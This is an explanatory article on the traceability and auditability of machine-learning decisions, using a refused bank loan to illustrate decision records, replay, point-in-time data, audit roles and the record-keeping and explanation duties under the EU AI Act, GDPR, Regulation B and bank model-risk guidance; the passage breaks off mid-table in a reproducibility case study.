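# Traceability and Auditability of Machine-Learning Decisions

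## What do traceability and auditability mean, and who carries out an audit?

Banks, courts, employers and public agencies use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. Traceability is the ability to link such an outcome back to the data, code, model version, settings and people that produced it. Auditability means that an independent party can examine the system, and the organisation around it, against stated criteria. Both matter most when somebody has to establish why a past decision came out as it did.

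Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a €10,000 loan in March. The bank's model puts her probability of default, the chance that she will fail to repay, at 0.34. The bank's limit is 0.30, so it refuses the loan. In October, the bank's internal audit department selects her file and asks why. By then the bank has retrained the model on newer loans, and a credit bureau has removed from her record a missed payment that belonged to somebody else. When the auditor enters her application into the current system, the score is 0.27, low enough for approval. The auditor cannot use this score to explain the refusal, because it comes from a different model and different data, and cannot tell how much of the gap between the scores each change explains.

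### From past loans to a refusal

To build such a model, a data scientist collects several years of old loans, along with what the bank knew about each borrower at the time of application and whether the borrower later defaulted. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute probabilities, until those probabilities closely fit the recorded outcomes. The data scientist keeps some loans out of the training to check the fit on unfamiliar borrowers. *Auditing artificial intelligence*, guidance from the Chartered IIA, the professional body for internal auditors in the UK and Ireland, contrasts this with traditional software, which follows predetermined rules. The contrast applies to how the model is made, since no programmer specified how much a missed payment adds to the risk. Once training ends, though, a credit model of this kind is normally a fixed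 calculation, so the same inputs to the same version should give the same score.

If the model is well calibrated, a score of 0.34 means that about 34 in every 100 applicants with that score would default. The bank's loan software turns the score into a decision by comparing it with the limit (the threshold) and applying business rules. One rule sends any score within 0.05 of the limit to a loan officer, who can overturn the result. An officer therefore reviewed this file and let the refusal stand. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count a process as automated decision-making whether it produces the decision itself or only information that a person relies on. That definition is sensible for an audit because the officer's part needs explaining as much as the score does.

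### What the words cover

Existing definitions of traceability differ mainly in how far back the trail should run. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines it as the degree to which relationships can be established between things such as requirements and tests. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that one should be able to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a behaviour at a given moment, and who is responsible for them. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) also includes how a system was created and for what purpose. Under this broadest definition, the trail in the loan case runs from the refusal through the score and the March version of the model to the training data, and to the committee that set the limit at 0.30.

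Part of the trail lies outside the bank. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, describes an approach called decision provenance, which follows data across technical and organisational boundaries. An auditor might need this approach to trace the mistaken missed payment, because the error arose at the credit bureau and inspecting the bank's model would not reveal it. The bank's own records can also lack detail. Tools that record versions of datasets and models often keep no history of individual training examples, according to *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026). A bank may therefore be able to identify the dataset used to train its model but not show what happened to the record of one old loan in it.

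Traceability depends on records. A decision record contains the inputs, model version, settings, output and threshold for one decision, along with any human action and the time. Lineage is the documented path from source data through processing and training to the deployed model. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and approvals. The organisation keeps it in a way that makes later changes detectable.

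Reproducibility means that a second run under the same conditions gives the same result. An auditor can test it by replay, running the stored March model on the stored March inputs to see whether the result is 0.34 again. Reperformance takes more work, because the auditor recalculates a result independently from the specification, for instance by writing new code for the ratio of debt to income. It can expose a mistake in the bank's code that replay would repeat. Both methods need point-in-time data, meaning data as they stood when the bank made its decision, before later corrections.

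Explainability is the degree to which people can understand why a model gave an output. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of provenance in language models, observes that writers on AI often conflate it with interpretability. A common aid to explaining an output is an attribution, a number that assigns part of the output to one input, such as the missed payment. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and context of use. They write that auditability can exist "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable", although both qualities help.

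The loan example shows that a decision can have some of these properties without the others. If the bank kept a complete decision record and replay gives exactly 0.34, the refusal is traceable and reproducible. But if the model adds up the results of two thousand small decision trees, hardly anyone could put the reason for the refusal into words. A second bank might explain clearly in a letter that it refused the applicant because of her missed payment, but overwrite the March model in June, leaving no means of checking that explanation. A third might publish its model's full design, which makes the model transparent, but delete every applicant's inputs after a month, leaving an auditor nothing to examine in her case.

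Good records are also not enough for an audit if the bank never wrote down a credit policy to test them against, or if a supplier refuses access. Cobbe and colleagues mention an Australian applicant who could not learn how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to a third party and was protected by intellectual property. Azarang describes a software pipeline that had both an evaluation suite and a gate to block bad releases. The tests had run, but the field that should have identified the system under test was empty in all fourteen evidence records of one build, so nobody could tell from the records what had been tested.

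Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewability as a broader aim. A process is reviewable when the organisation keeps suitable technical and organisational records at every stage, from commissioning and model building to individual decisions and their later investigation. The idea comes from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public decision mostly examines the process rather than the merits. It checks whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and avoided even the appearance of bias. Cobbe and colleagues think a reviewer can examine much of a model-driven process in the same way, without understanding the model's workings, by looking at who selected the inputs, which data went into training and how staff used the output. They do not want organisations to record everything, because too much badly presented information can also obscure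 a process. They worry more often that staff will not think to record facts that later matter. A typical gap would be missing minutes from the meeting that set the 0.30 limit. Verma and colleagues treat reviewability as part of auditability, and the two overlap heavily.

The accounting scholar Michael Power (2019) argues in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* that audits change organisations, which build control systems and reporting structures in order to be "made auditable". Suppose the bank's software requires loan officers to pick one of eight reasons before they close a refused case. Auditors can then count the reasons, but officers may start to think in those eight categories. Power acknowledges the usual complaint that procedure crowds out purpose, but he also sees a gain, because keeping accounts of a value such as fair treatment can make it visible and workable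 inside an organisation. His argument is theoretical and concerns accounting in general. Applied to machine learning, it suggests that tidy records are evidence of preparation for an audit and only indirectly evidence of good decisions.

### Who audits

The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* finds no settled meaning for "algorithmic audit", which can refer to a company's assessment of itself as well as a rigorous independent review. Social scientists use "audit" for a kind of field experiment. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, describes one in which researchers sent employers similar fictitious CVs under different names, and those with white-sounding names drew 50% more callbacks. Such an experiment can reveal a pattern across many decisions without access to the employer's records, but it cannot reconstruct a particular decision. Mökander defines an audit as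 a structured process that compares an entity's past or present behaviour with predefined standards, regulations or norms, and this is the sense that fits the loan case.

Inside a large organisation, responsibilities usually follow the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a new version dated 8 July 2026, though Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary from a risk-software company, judges it not materially different from the 2020 text. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, sets out the roles:

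- The first line owns and manages risk day to day. In the example this is the lending department, together with the technical staff who build and run the model.
- The second line supplies expertise, monitoring and challenge. The bank's credit-risk and compliance teams belong here, as would a team that validates models.
- The third line is internal audit, the audit function, which gives the board independent assurance and takes no management decisions.

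The separation is less clean in practice. About 32% of internal audit leaders also have some second-line work, according to survey results in The IIA's *New research highlights increased synergy between internal audit and risk management*. If the bank's head of internal audit also supervised the team that validated the credit model, an audit of that validation would amount to self-review, and the IIA's statement requires safeguards for such cases. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) stresses that auditors can work with others and still be independent. An auditor would need to talk to the data scientists to answer the October question.

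Outsiders tend to find internal audits less credible, partly because, as Verma and colleagues note, organisations rarely share the results. External auditors come from accounting firms, specialist companies, universities or civil society, and may work with or without the organisation's invitation. Regulators examine whether systems meet legal duties. Public audit offices do the same for government systems and report on how public bodies use them. The *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, which Germany's federal audit office, the Bundesrechnungshof, wrote with its counterparts in Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK, gives government auditors a catalogue for auditing these systems.

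If the bank bought its model, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The provider may hold the training data and the bank may hold the March application, so neither could answer internal audit's question from its own files.

### Who knows what about a decision

Internal auditors need not be data engineers, in the view of Chartered IIA, but they have to know when they need one and be able to understand the answer. Job titles vary between organisations, and in a small bank one person may hold several of these roles. A typical division of knowledge about the refused loan would be this:

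| Role | What this person can tell the auditor |
|---|---|
| Data scientist | Why the model predicts default as it does, which old loans and inputs went into training, and how it performed in tests |
| Data engineer | Where the income and debt figures came from, what processing altered them, and when the credit bureau's file arrived |
| Machine-learning engineer | Which model version was live in March, with which settings, and when its successor took over |
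| Programmer | How the loan software rounded the score, compared it with the limit and passed the case to an officer |
| Product owner | What the bank wanted the model to achieve, who chose 0.30 and what they traded off |

The auditor should also question the loan officer, because only the officer can say what appeared on the screen and why the refusal stood.

Knowledge gets lost between these people. The UK's National Audit Office (NAO) warns in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that a model's developers almost never own it within the decision process, and that product owners may fail to pass on their requirements. Developers often concentrate on a numerical measure of performance and neglect compliance, transparency or fairness. Each person could then accurately describe their own work to the auditor, even if the bank had built a model that didn't meet the product owner's requirements.

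### Two questions an audit can ask

Someone who asks "Why did the bank refuse this loan?" may want to know whether the system worked as specified. The auditor replays the score, checks that the software applied the right limit and confirms that the officer had authority over the case. Because the credit bureau's file contained a wrong entry, the answer also depends on what the specification required of the bank. The system worked as specified if the bank only had to use the file as received, but it failed if the bank had to verify a missed payment before relying on it.

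The same question can also mean "Was the specification right?", and a little arithmetic shows why replay cannot settle that. Say the bank earns €3,000 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €7,000 on one that defaults. For a probability of default *p*, its expected profit is

(1 − *p*) × 3,000 − *p* × 7,000

which is zero at *p* = 3,000 / (3,000 + 7,000) = 0.30. That is where the limit came from. At 0.34 the bank expects to lose €400, so it refuses. But suppose the figure of €7,000 dates from a recession and a default now costs €5,000. The break-even point moves to 3,000 / 8,000 = 0.375, and the same applicant, at the same 0.34, brings an expected profit of €280. Every component worked and the bank turned away a customer it should have wanted. Other doubts about the specification have nothing to do with profit, such as whether the model should use an applicant's postcode at all.

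Research on engineered systems cited by Mökander suggests that errors of this sort are common, since most accidents stemmed from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than failed components. Credit models may differ, but an auditor who tests only conformity to the specification cannot find out whether they do. Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine a system's properties and its outputs for different inputs, from process-oriented audits, which examine governance and quality management, and he wants auditors to combine them. Replay and reperformance are technology-oriented methods, but the cost estimate behind the 0.30 limit is more likely to surface in committee papers or an interview with the product owner.

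The legal distinction between process and merits does not exactly match these two questions. A court that does not review the merits may still ask whether a decision-maker took irrelevant factors into account. For a model, that means examining the choice of inputs and training data, which is part of the specification. Azarang makes a further distinction, using "justifiability" for whether the evidence available when a system was released supported putting it into use. For the bank, that means looking at the tests and approvals that preceded the March model's launch and excluding anything the bank learned from later defaults.

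If the product owner never wrote a specification, the auditor has nothing to test the system against and must first use emails, code and people's memories to work out what the bank meant it to do.

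## What do the law and auditing standards require?

Laws and professional standards give an auditor criteria to test a model against, even if the bank never wrote down what the model should do. They contain three duties that people often confuse: keeping records, explaining a decision to the person it affects, and giving examiners access. An organisation can meet one and fail another. An applicant's right to an explanation does not entitle her to see the logs, and internal audit gets its access to them from the board, not from a supervisor's power to inspect them.

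### Records under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest duties for high-risk systems. Annex III to the Act lists credit assessment among the high-risk uses, as the National Law Review notes. A bank that builds a credit model for its own use has the duties of both a provider and a deployer.

A provider must draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market or into service and keep it up to date, according to Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation*, which reproduces the original wording. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents, including the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, allows smaller companies to use a simplified form. The statement of purpose is especially useful to an auditor, who can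 compare it with how the lending department uses the scores.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system after release, and help the deployer monitor it in operation. The article sets a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, so the fields for a credit model remain open. A bank could argue that logs which reveal a rising error rate are enough, even if they omit the inputs for a particular applicant. An auditor could answer that the article requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system", and that a system for deciding on individual loans therefore needs records of individual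 loans. The auditor has the better argument, but the article does not settle the point.

The EU AI Act requires organisations to keep documentation much longer than logs. Under *Article 18* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), providers must keep the technical documentation, the quality-management documents and the declaration of conformity available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. *Article 18* does not list the trained model. Providers and deployers must keep logs under their control for at least six months, under *Article 19* (Mishcon de Reya) and *Article 26* (European Commission) respectively.

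An ordinary company could lawfully have deleted a log from March by October. The auditor would then find extensive documentation of the model but nothing about the refusal. Banks, by contrast, must keep these logs as part of their documentation under financial services law, so a bank's auditor has to look up the retention period there. Data protection law may also require earlier deletion.

A written retention policy is weak evidence of compliance. Most mid-sized companies have one, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. But they often lack proof that the policy covers the AI system in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve its logs. An auditor can test both by choosing an old case and asking the technical staff for its log.

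### When the duties begin

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment of 8 July 2026 that postponed them took effect on 27 July. Articles 11, 12, 18, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including credit models. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

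Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer. If a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Suppose the bank's credit model is already running in December 2027 and the bank retrains it on newer loans the following spring. The amendment has no test for whether retraining is a significant change in design. To argue either way, the bank needs to know when the model first went into service and exactly what it changed. Without a version history, the bank may be unable to establish whether the record-keeping rules apply.

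The technical standards are also unfinished. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard listed for this purpose in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, has been published and the rest are still in development. Two texts deal with logging. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft by June 2026, while its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, gives the international text a 2026 number but still lists the European version as a final draft. An auditor can borrow ideas from these documents, but following them does not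 yet give a system the legal presumption.

### Explaining a decision to the person affected

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer of an AI system, even if a supplier built it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions the deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

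A recital printed beside the provision in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties, and this one makes the loan officer's role important. The bank can argue that officers exercise real judgement if they overturn one in five of the cases they review, but if they confirm nearly every refusal within ten seconds, it will struggle to show that the decisions were not based mainly on the score.

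It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. Article 86 is not among the postponed parts of the Act, so it appears to apply from the general start date of 2 August 2026. The Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gave that date before the amendment. But the EU did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The exemption for existing systems also covers the whole Act except its list of prohibited practices. Read literally, it would exempt any deployer whose system is in service before December 2027 and does not change significantly afterwards. This is not a good reason for a bank to refuse a request today, because other EU law may already entitle the applicant to an answer. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. For consumer loans, the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive has its own right to an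 explanation when a credit assessment involves automated processing.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which resisted disclosure by citing trade secrets. The Viennese court that referred the case observed that the information Dun & Bradstreet did release suggested the customer had good creditworthiness, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

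The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation does not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. People need to understand a decision well enough to exercise their GDPR right to contest it. The Court suggested that it might be enough for a company to tell the person the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

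The bank could do this for the refused loan by running the March model on the March inputs with the missed payment removed. If the probability of default fell from 0.34 to 0.24, the bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan without the missed payment. The bank therefore needs the old model and the old inputs to give such an explanation reliably, even though Article 18 does not oblige it to keep the model. An auditor who reviews such letters should check that each one describes the calculation behind that applicant's decision rather than giving a plausible general account of credit scoring.

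Under the judgment, a company that claims information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot fix the outcome in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally excluded access when disclosure would endanger a trade secret. Courts across the EU must follow the judgment when they interpret the GDPR.

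The GDPR right is clearest when no human takes a meaningful part in the decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That score came from an outside agency, whereas the bank in the example calculates its own and sends borderline cases to an officer. The applicant's position under the GDPR therefore depends largely on what the officer did.

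In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to give reasons for refusing credit, whether or not it used a model. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered, and the official commentary advises that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The rule has no exception for models that are hard to interpret.

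The commentary also describes ways of finding the principal reasons in a points-based scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. It then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls. The choice of comparison group can change the answer, as this invented case shows:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
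|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Debt relative to income | 14 | 20 | 32 |

Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, the applicant falls short by 10 points on payment history and 6 on debt, so payment history comes first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 12 and 18, so debt comes first. The commentary accepts both methods. An auditor should find out which one the lender chose, recalculate the shortfalls and compare them with the reasons in the letter. Regulation B helps because it generally requires lenders to keep the application, the information they used and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer.

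American applicants do not have a general right to learn how a factor counted against them. A lender's letter may list "length of residence" as a reason without explaining that the applicant had moved too recently. That would probably fall short of the explanation the Court of Justice described. But the American duty to give reasons covers refusals by a human lender, which the GDPR right to information about automated decisions does not.

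### Letting an examiner in

None of these rights lets the applicant inspect the bank's system. The AI Act gives that power only to authorities, and Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with them. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can obtain a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can demand source code if they need it to assess whether a system conforms to the Act and other checks have proved insufficient. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can request documentation through the market surveillance authorities.

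The 2026 amendment gave the European Commission's AI Office detailed inspection powers. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The Office can also order a company to provide access to an AI system and explain it, appoint independent auditors to help, and require the company to preserve data. These powers cover AI systems built on a general-purpose model developed by the same provider or another company in its group, as well as AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would normally still supervise a bank's own credit model.

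The Office generally has five years from an infringement to use its enforcement powers, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months. An order to preserve data cannot recover what a company has already deleted. Organisations that expect scrutiny therefore have a practical reason to keep logs for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

### Model-risk rules for banks

In 2011, long before the AI Act, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused models, so even a sound model can create risk if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough knowledge, independence and influence to get a model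 changed.

Validation under SR 11-7 had three parts. Validators assessed whether the model's design and assumptions were sound, monitored whether it continued to work as intended, and compared its predictions with what later happened. For the loan model, that comparison would test its calibration. Since the bank refuses most applicants with scores near 0.34, it has few outcomes to compare with those scores. Validators would have to rely on the loans that officers approved and on older data, and the borrowers in either may not resemble the people the bank refused.

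Under SR 11-7, internal auditors were also to assess whether the whole framework for managing model risk was effective, without repeating the validators' work. They had to verify that the bank's list of models was accurate and complete, that validations took place on time and that model owners followed the policy. Documentation had to be detailed enough for somebody unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and what its limits were. An auditor can test this by asking a data scientist from another team to explain the model from its documentation.

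In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance. It leaves more to each bank's judgement and is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers conventional machine-learning models, but not generative or agentic AI. Like SR 11-7, it does not have the force of law. Banks took SR 11-7 seriously anyway, because examiners used it to judge whether a bank was managing its risks soundly.

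Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers at federal level, published the final version in September 2025. The guideline covers models that an institution buys or builds, including AI and machine-learning models. Each institution should keep an inventory of its models, rate their risk and manage them from the initial rationale through development, review and use to retirement, with closer scrutiny for riskier models. An auditor would check that the inventory is complete, that the ratings are credible and that the level of review matches them. Although E-23 is a guideline rather than a statute, the supervisor expects institutions to follow it and can act against those that manage their risks badly.

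### Standards for auditors

The IIA's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, updated in 2024, covers governance, management and internal audit, following the Three Lines Model. An auditor who uses it first finds out where the organisation uses AI, then examines who oversees that use and how managers control data, security and suppliers. This is a sensible way to plan an audit, but it gives no criteria for judging whether 0.30 is a reasonable limit or for deciding which fields a decision record needs.

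The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards*, in effect since January 2025, carry more weight because internal audit departments must meet them to claim conformance, which some regulators and boards insist on. The standards require auditors to identify criteria for each audit. If management has no adequate criteria, for example because the product owner never wrote a credit policy, the auditors must work out suitable ones with management or the board rather than invent their own.

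The standards also require the audit itself to be traceable. Auditors must document their work so that another competent person could repeat it and reach the same results. An auditor who replays the March score should therefore record the model version, the inputs and the code used for the test, because nobody could repeat the work from a screenshot showing 0.34.

COBIT, an IT governance framework from the professional association ISACA, includes a practice on traceability, DSS06.05. Under it, an organisation should be able to trace business information back to the event that produced it and to the people accountable. The organisation should also capture source information and transaction records, decide how long to keep them and dispose of them on schedule. COBIT is voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or the organisation's own policy makes it compulsory.

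ISACA wrote the practice for business processes in general, where the event might be an order or a payment. An auditor applying it to the loan would trace the refusal to the application, the credit bureau's file and the officer. The practice does not specifically require the model version or the training data, so an auditor who followed it mechanically could trace the paperwork and miss the retraining. Its requirement for accountable people is still useful, because a log often records a software account rather than the person who made the choice.

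The table sets out the main duties and the evidence an auditor could reasonably accept for each.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Evidence that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation (AI Act, Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | National authorities | Current documentation with purpose and version history, available for ten years |
| Keep logs (AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer, for logs under their control | Authorities that enforce the Act | The log of an old case, retrieved on request, and a retention setting that covers this system |
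| Explain a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Deployer | Person affected | A clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, consistent with the record of any human review |
| Explain the logic of an automated decision (GDPR) | Organisation responsible for the data processing | Person affected; the authority or court if there is a dispute over trade secrets | An intelligible explanation that matches the calculation behind this decision |
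| Give reasons for refusing credit (Regulation B) | US lender | Applicant | A notice with the specific principal reasons, and the calculation that selected them |
| Give access to examiners (AI Act) | Provider and deployer | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | Documents, data and system access on request, with staff who can explain them |
| Manage model risk (US guidance and E-23, neither of them a statute) | US banks; Canadian federally regulated institutions | Financial supervisor | A complete model inventory, validation reports, monitoring results and proof that staff fixed the problems they found |
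| Document the audit (*Global Internal Audit Standards*, mandatory for departments that claim conformity) | Internal auditors | Board and reviewers of the audit's quality | Working papers that let another auditor repeat the test |
| Trace information events (COBIT DSS06.05, voluntary) | Organisation that adopts COBIT | Its own board and management | Source records that lead to a named accountable person, and a retention schedule that staff follow |

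## What must be recorded so that a decision can be traced and re-run?

To re-run the March loan refusal, the auditor needs the model, the applicant's data and the lending rules exactly as they stood in March. To trace it, the auditor also needs to know where each of these came from and who approved it. The bank probably keeps this information in separate systems, with the credit bureau's file in a database, the training code elsewhere and the loan software's records in its own log. The bank therefore has to decide in advance what to keep at each step and use shared identifiers to link the records.

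### The links from source data to loan officer

Several of these records rely on hashes. A hash is a short code that a fixed procedure calculates from the contents of a file. If a single character changes, the hash almost certainly changes too, so an auditor can later use a stored hash to check whether the file has changed.

| Link | What to store | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source data | Old loans and credit bureau files as the bank received them, with source, date of receipt and hash | What did the bank know, and since when? |
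| Features | The inputs the bank computed from those data, such as the ratio of debt to income | Did the bank turn raw figures into model inputs correctly? |
| Code | The exact version of the code for preparing data, training and scoring, with the versions of all software libraries | Which program ran? |
| Training run | Dataset version, settings, random seed, hardware and test results | How did this model come about, and could somebody make it again? |
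| Model version | The trained model file, its hash and its approval | Is this the model the bank approved? |
| Deployment settings | The dates on which each version went live and ended, and its configuration | Which model was in use that day? |
| Input | Every value the model received for this applicant | What did the score rest on? |
| Output | The score before and after rounding | What did the model calculate? |
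| Threshold | The limit and business rules in force, who set them and why | Why did 0.34 lead to a refusal? |
| Human override | Who reviewed the case, what was on the screen, when, with what result and for what reason | Did a person exercise judgement? |

The bank should keep both the raw figures and the features. With the features alone, an auditor can re-run the score but cannot check how the ratio of debt to income was calculated. If the bank keeps only the raw figures, the auditor may be unable to reproduce the score. For example, when an applicant leaves the income field blank, the code might fill in the average for all applicants, €2,900 a month, and an auditor who did not know this would not have the number the model used.

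The bank must also keep the model file itself, because an auditor cannot run a version number.

Records from different systems often cannot be linked. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a payment that a fraud model scores at 0.72, just under the 0.75 that would trigger a review. The payment goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent, so investigators need the score, the threshold, the reasons for setting it there and the rules that ran. But the system that runs the model and the system that applies the rules may keep separate logs, in different formats and for different periods. The bank can reduce this risk by having every system log the same reference number for a payment and keep its logs for the same length of time.

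Some useful records concern the design of the model rather than its operation. SE-ML's *Provide Audit Trails*, a short practice guide for machine-learning teams, recommends keeping a description of the training data's distribution, a list of known failure modes, and checklists that explain why the team preferred one model to another. An auditor would need these to assess whether the specification was right.

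### Data as they stood in March

Suppose the bank did keep the March model, and in October the auditor runs it on the applicant's current credit bureau file. The bureau has corrected that file twice since March. It deleted the mistaken missed payment and raised one of her debts from €2,000 to €5,000. The model now gives a score of 0.28, which is below the limit of 0.30, so the software proposes an approval and the March refusal looks like a malfunction. The auditor can reproduce the March score of 0.34 only with the file as it stood in March.

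| Model | Credit bureau data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | March | 0.34 |
| March | March, without the missed payment | 0.24 |
| March | October, with both corrections | 0.28 |
| October | October, with both corrections | 0.27 |

These runs also show why the current system gives 0.27. Correcting the data lowered the score by 0.06, and the new model lowered it by another 0.01. But the split depends on the order of the changes. If the October model gives 0.31 on the March data, then changing the model first lowers the score by 0.03, and correcting the data then lowers it by 0.04. An auditor reporting this split should state the order or give both versions.

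Many databases keep only the latest value, so the €2,000 disappears when the bureau sends €5,000. To prevent this, a data engineer can store two dates with every value:

| Debt | Date it describes | Date the bank received it |
|---|---|---|
| €2,000 | 1 March | 5 March |
| €5,000 | 1 March | 20 June |

If the bank decided on 12 March, the auditor queries the database for her debt on 1 March as the bank knew it on 12 March, and gets €2,000. A query for her debt on 1 March as the bank knows it today returns €5,000. Alternatively, the bank can save a copy of all inputs with each decision. That is simpler to audit and still works after somebody restructures the database, but it creates more copies of personal data.

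A replay that gives 0.34 also repeats the bureau's mistakes. Solozobov notes that decision logs in general preserve what a system received, even if it should have received something different. In his example, a transaction that would score 0.85 on current data scores 0.62 on stale data and escapes review. Its record looks just like that of a harmless transaction. To find such cases, an auditor has to compare the stored inputs with an independent source, which for the loan means the credit bureau's history of corrections.

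### Replaying a decision and retraining the model

Replay uses the trained model as it is, while retraining repeats the process that produced the model, starting from the old loans. An auditor who wants to know why the bank refused this applicant needs only a replay. Retraining is much harder to do exactly, but it is useful if the auditor doubts the model's documentation, for instance because a data scientist may have left some loans out of the training data without recording it.

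Many training programs make random choices. A program that builds decision trees may train each tree on a random subset of the loans, and a neural network usually starts from random parameters. The computer derives these choices from a starting number called the random seed. The same program with the same seed makes the same choices, so the bank should store the seed with the record of the training run.

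Training code also depends on libraries, which are packages of code that other people maintain. A new version of a library may change a default setting or a calculation method, so the same training code can produce a different model or stop working.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because it stores most decimal fractions with limited precision and rounds after each step. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors, which carry out many calculations at once, may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. In a replay, the effect is normally tiny and matters only if a score lies almost exactly on the decision threshold. In training, each step builds on the one before, so small differences can grow into noticeably different parameters. Auditors should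 therefore set a tolerance before the test, for example that a replayed score must agree with the original to six decimal places and lead to the same decision.

For his Munich doctoral thesis, *Auditing Framework of ML Models Applied in Medicine*, Schwarz (2025) tried to reproduce a system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. He ran into nearly all these problems, even though the conditions were unusually good. The developers had published their code, instructions and a list of 119 software packages with version numbers, and researchers could apply for access to the patient data, which came from four hospital databases.

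The developers had not recorded which version of ricu, a package that prepares the hospital data, they had used. The current version caused an error, and Schwarz learned only through an informal discussion that they had used version 0.4.0. His graphics processor needed a newer release of PyTorch, a library for neural networks, so he had to upgrade many other packages and rewrite parts of the code. One of the four types of model, a logistic regression, did not reach a stable solution on three of the four databases, although each run lasted nearly 14 days.

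The first numerical differences appeared after Schwarz prepared the data, when his averages and variances differed from the developers' only at the tenth to twelfth decimal place. Later he had to switch off an automatic check that two sets of numbers agreed, because the graphics processor calculated less precisely. The table compares results for the best model's predictions for hospitals outside its training data.

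| Measure | Developers | Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
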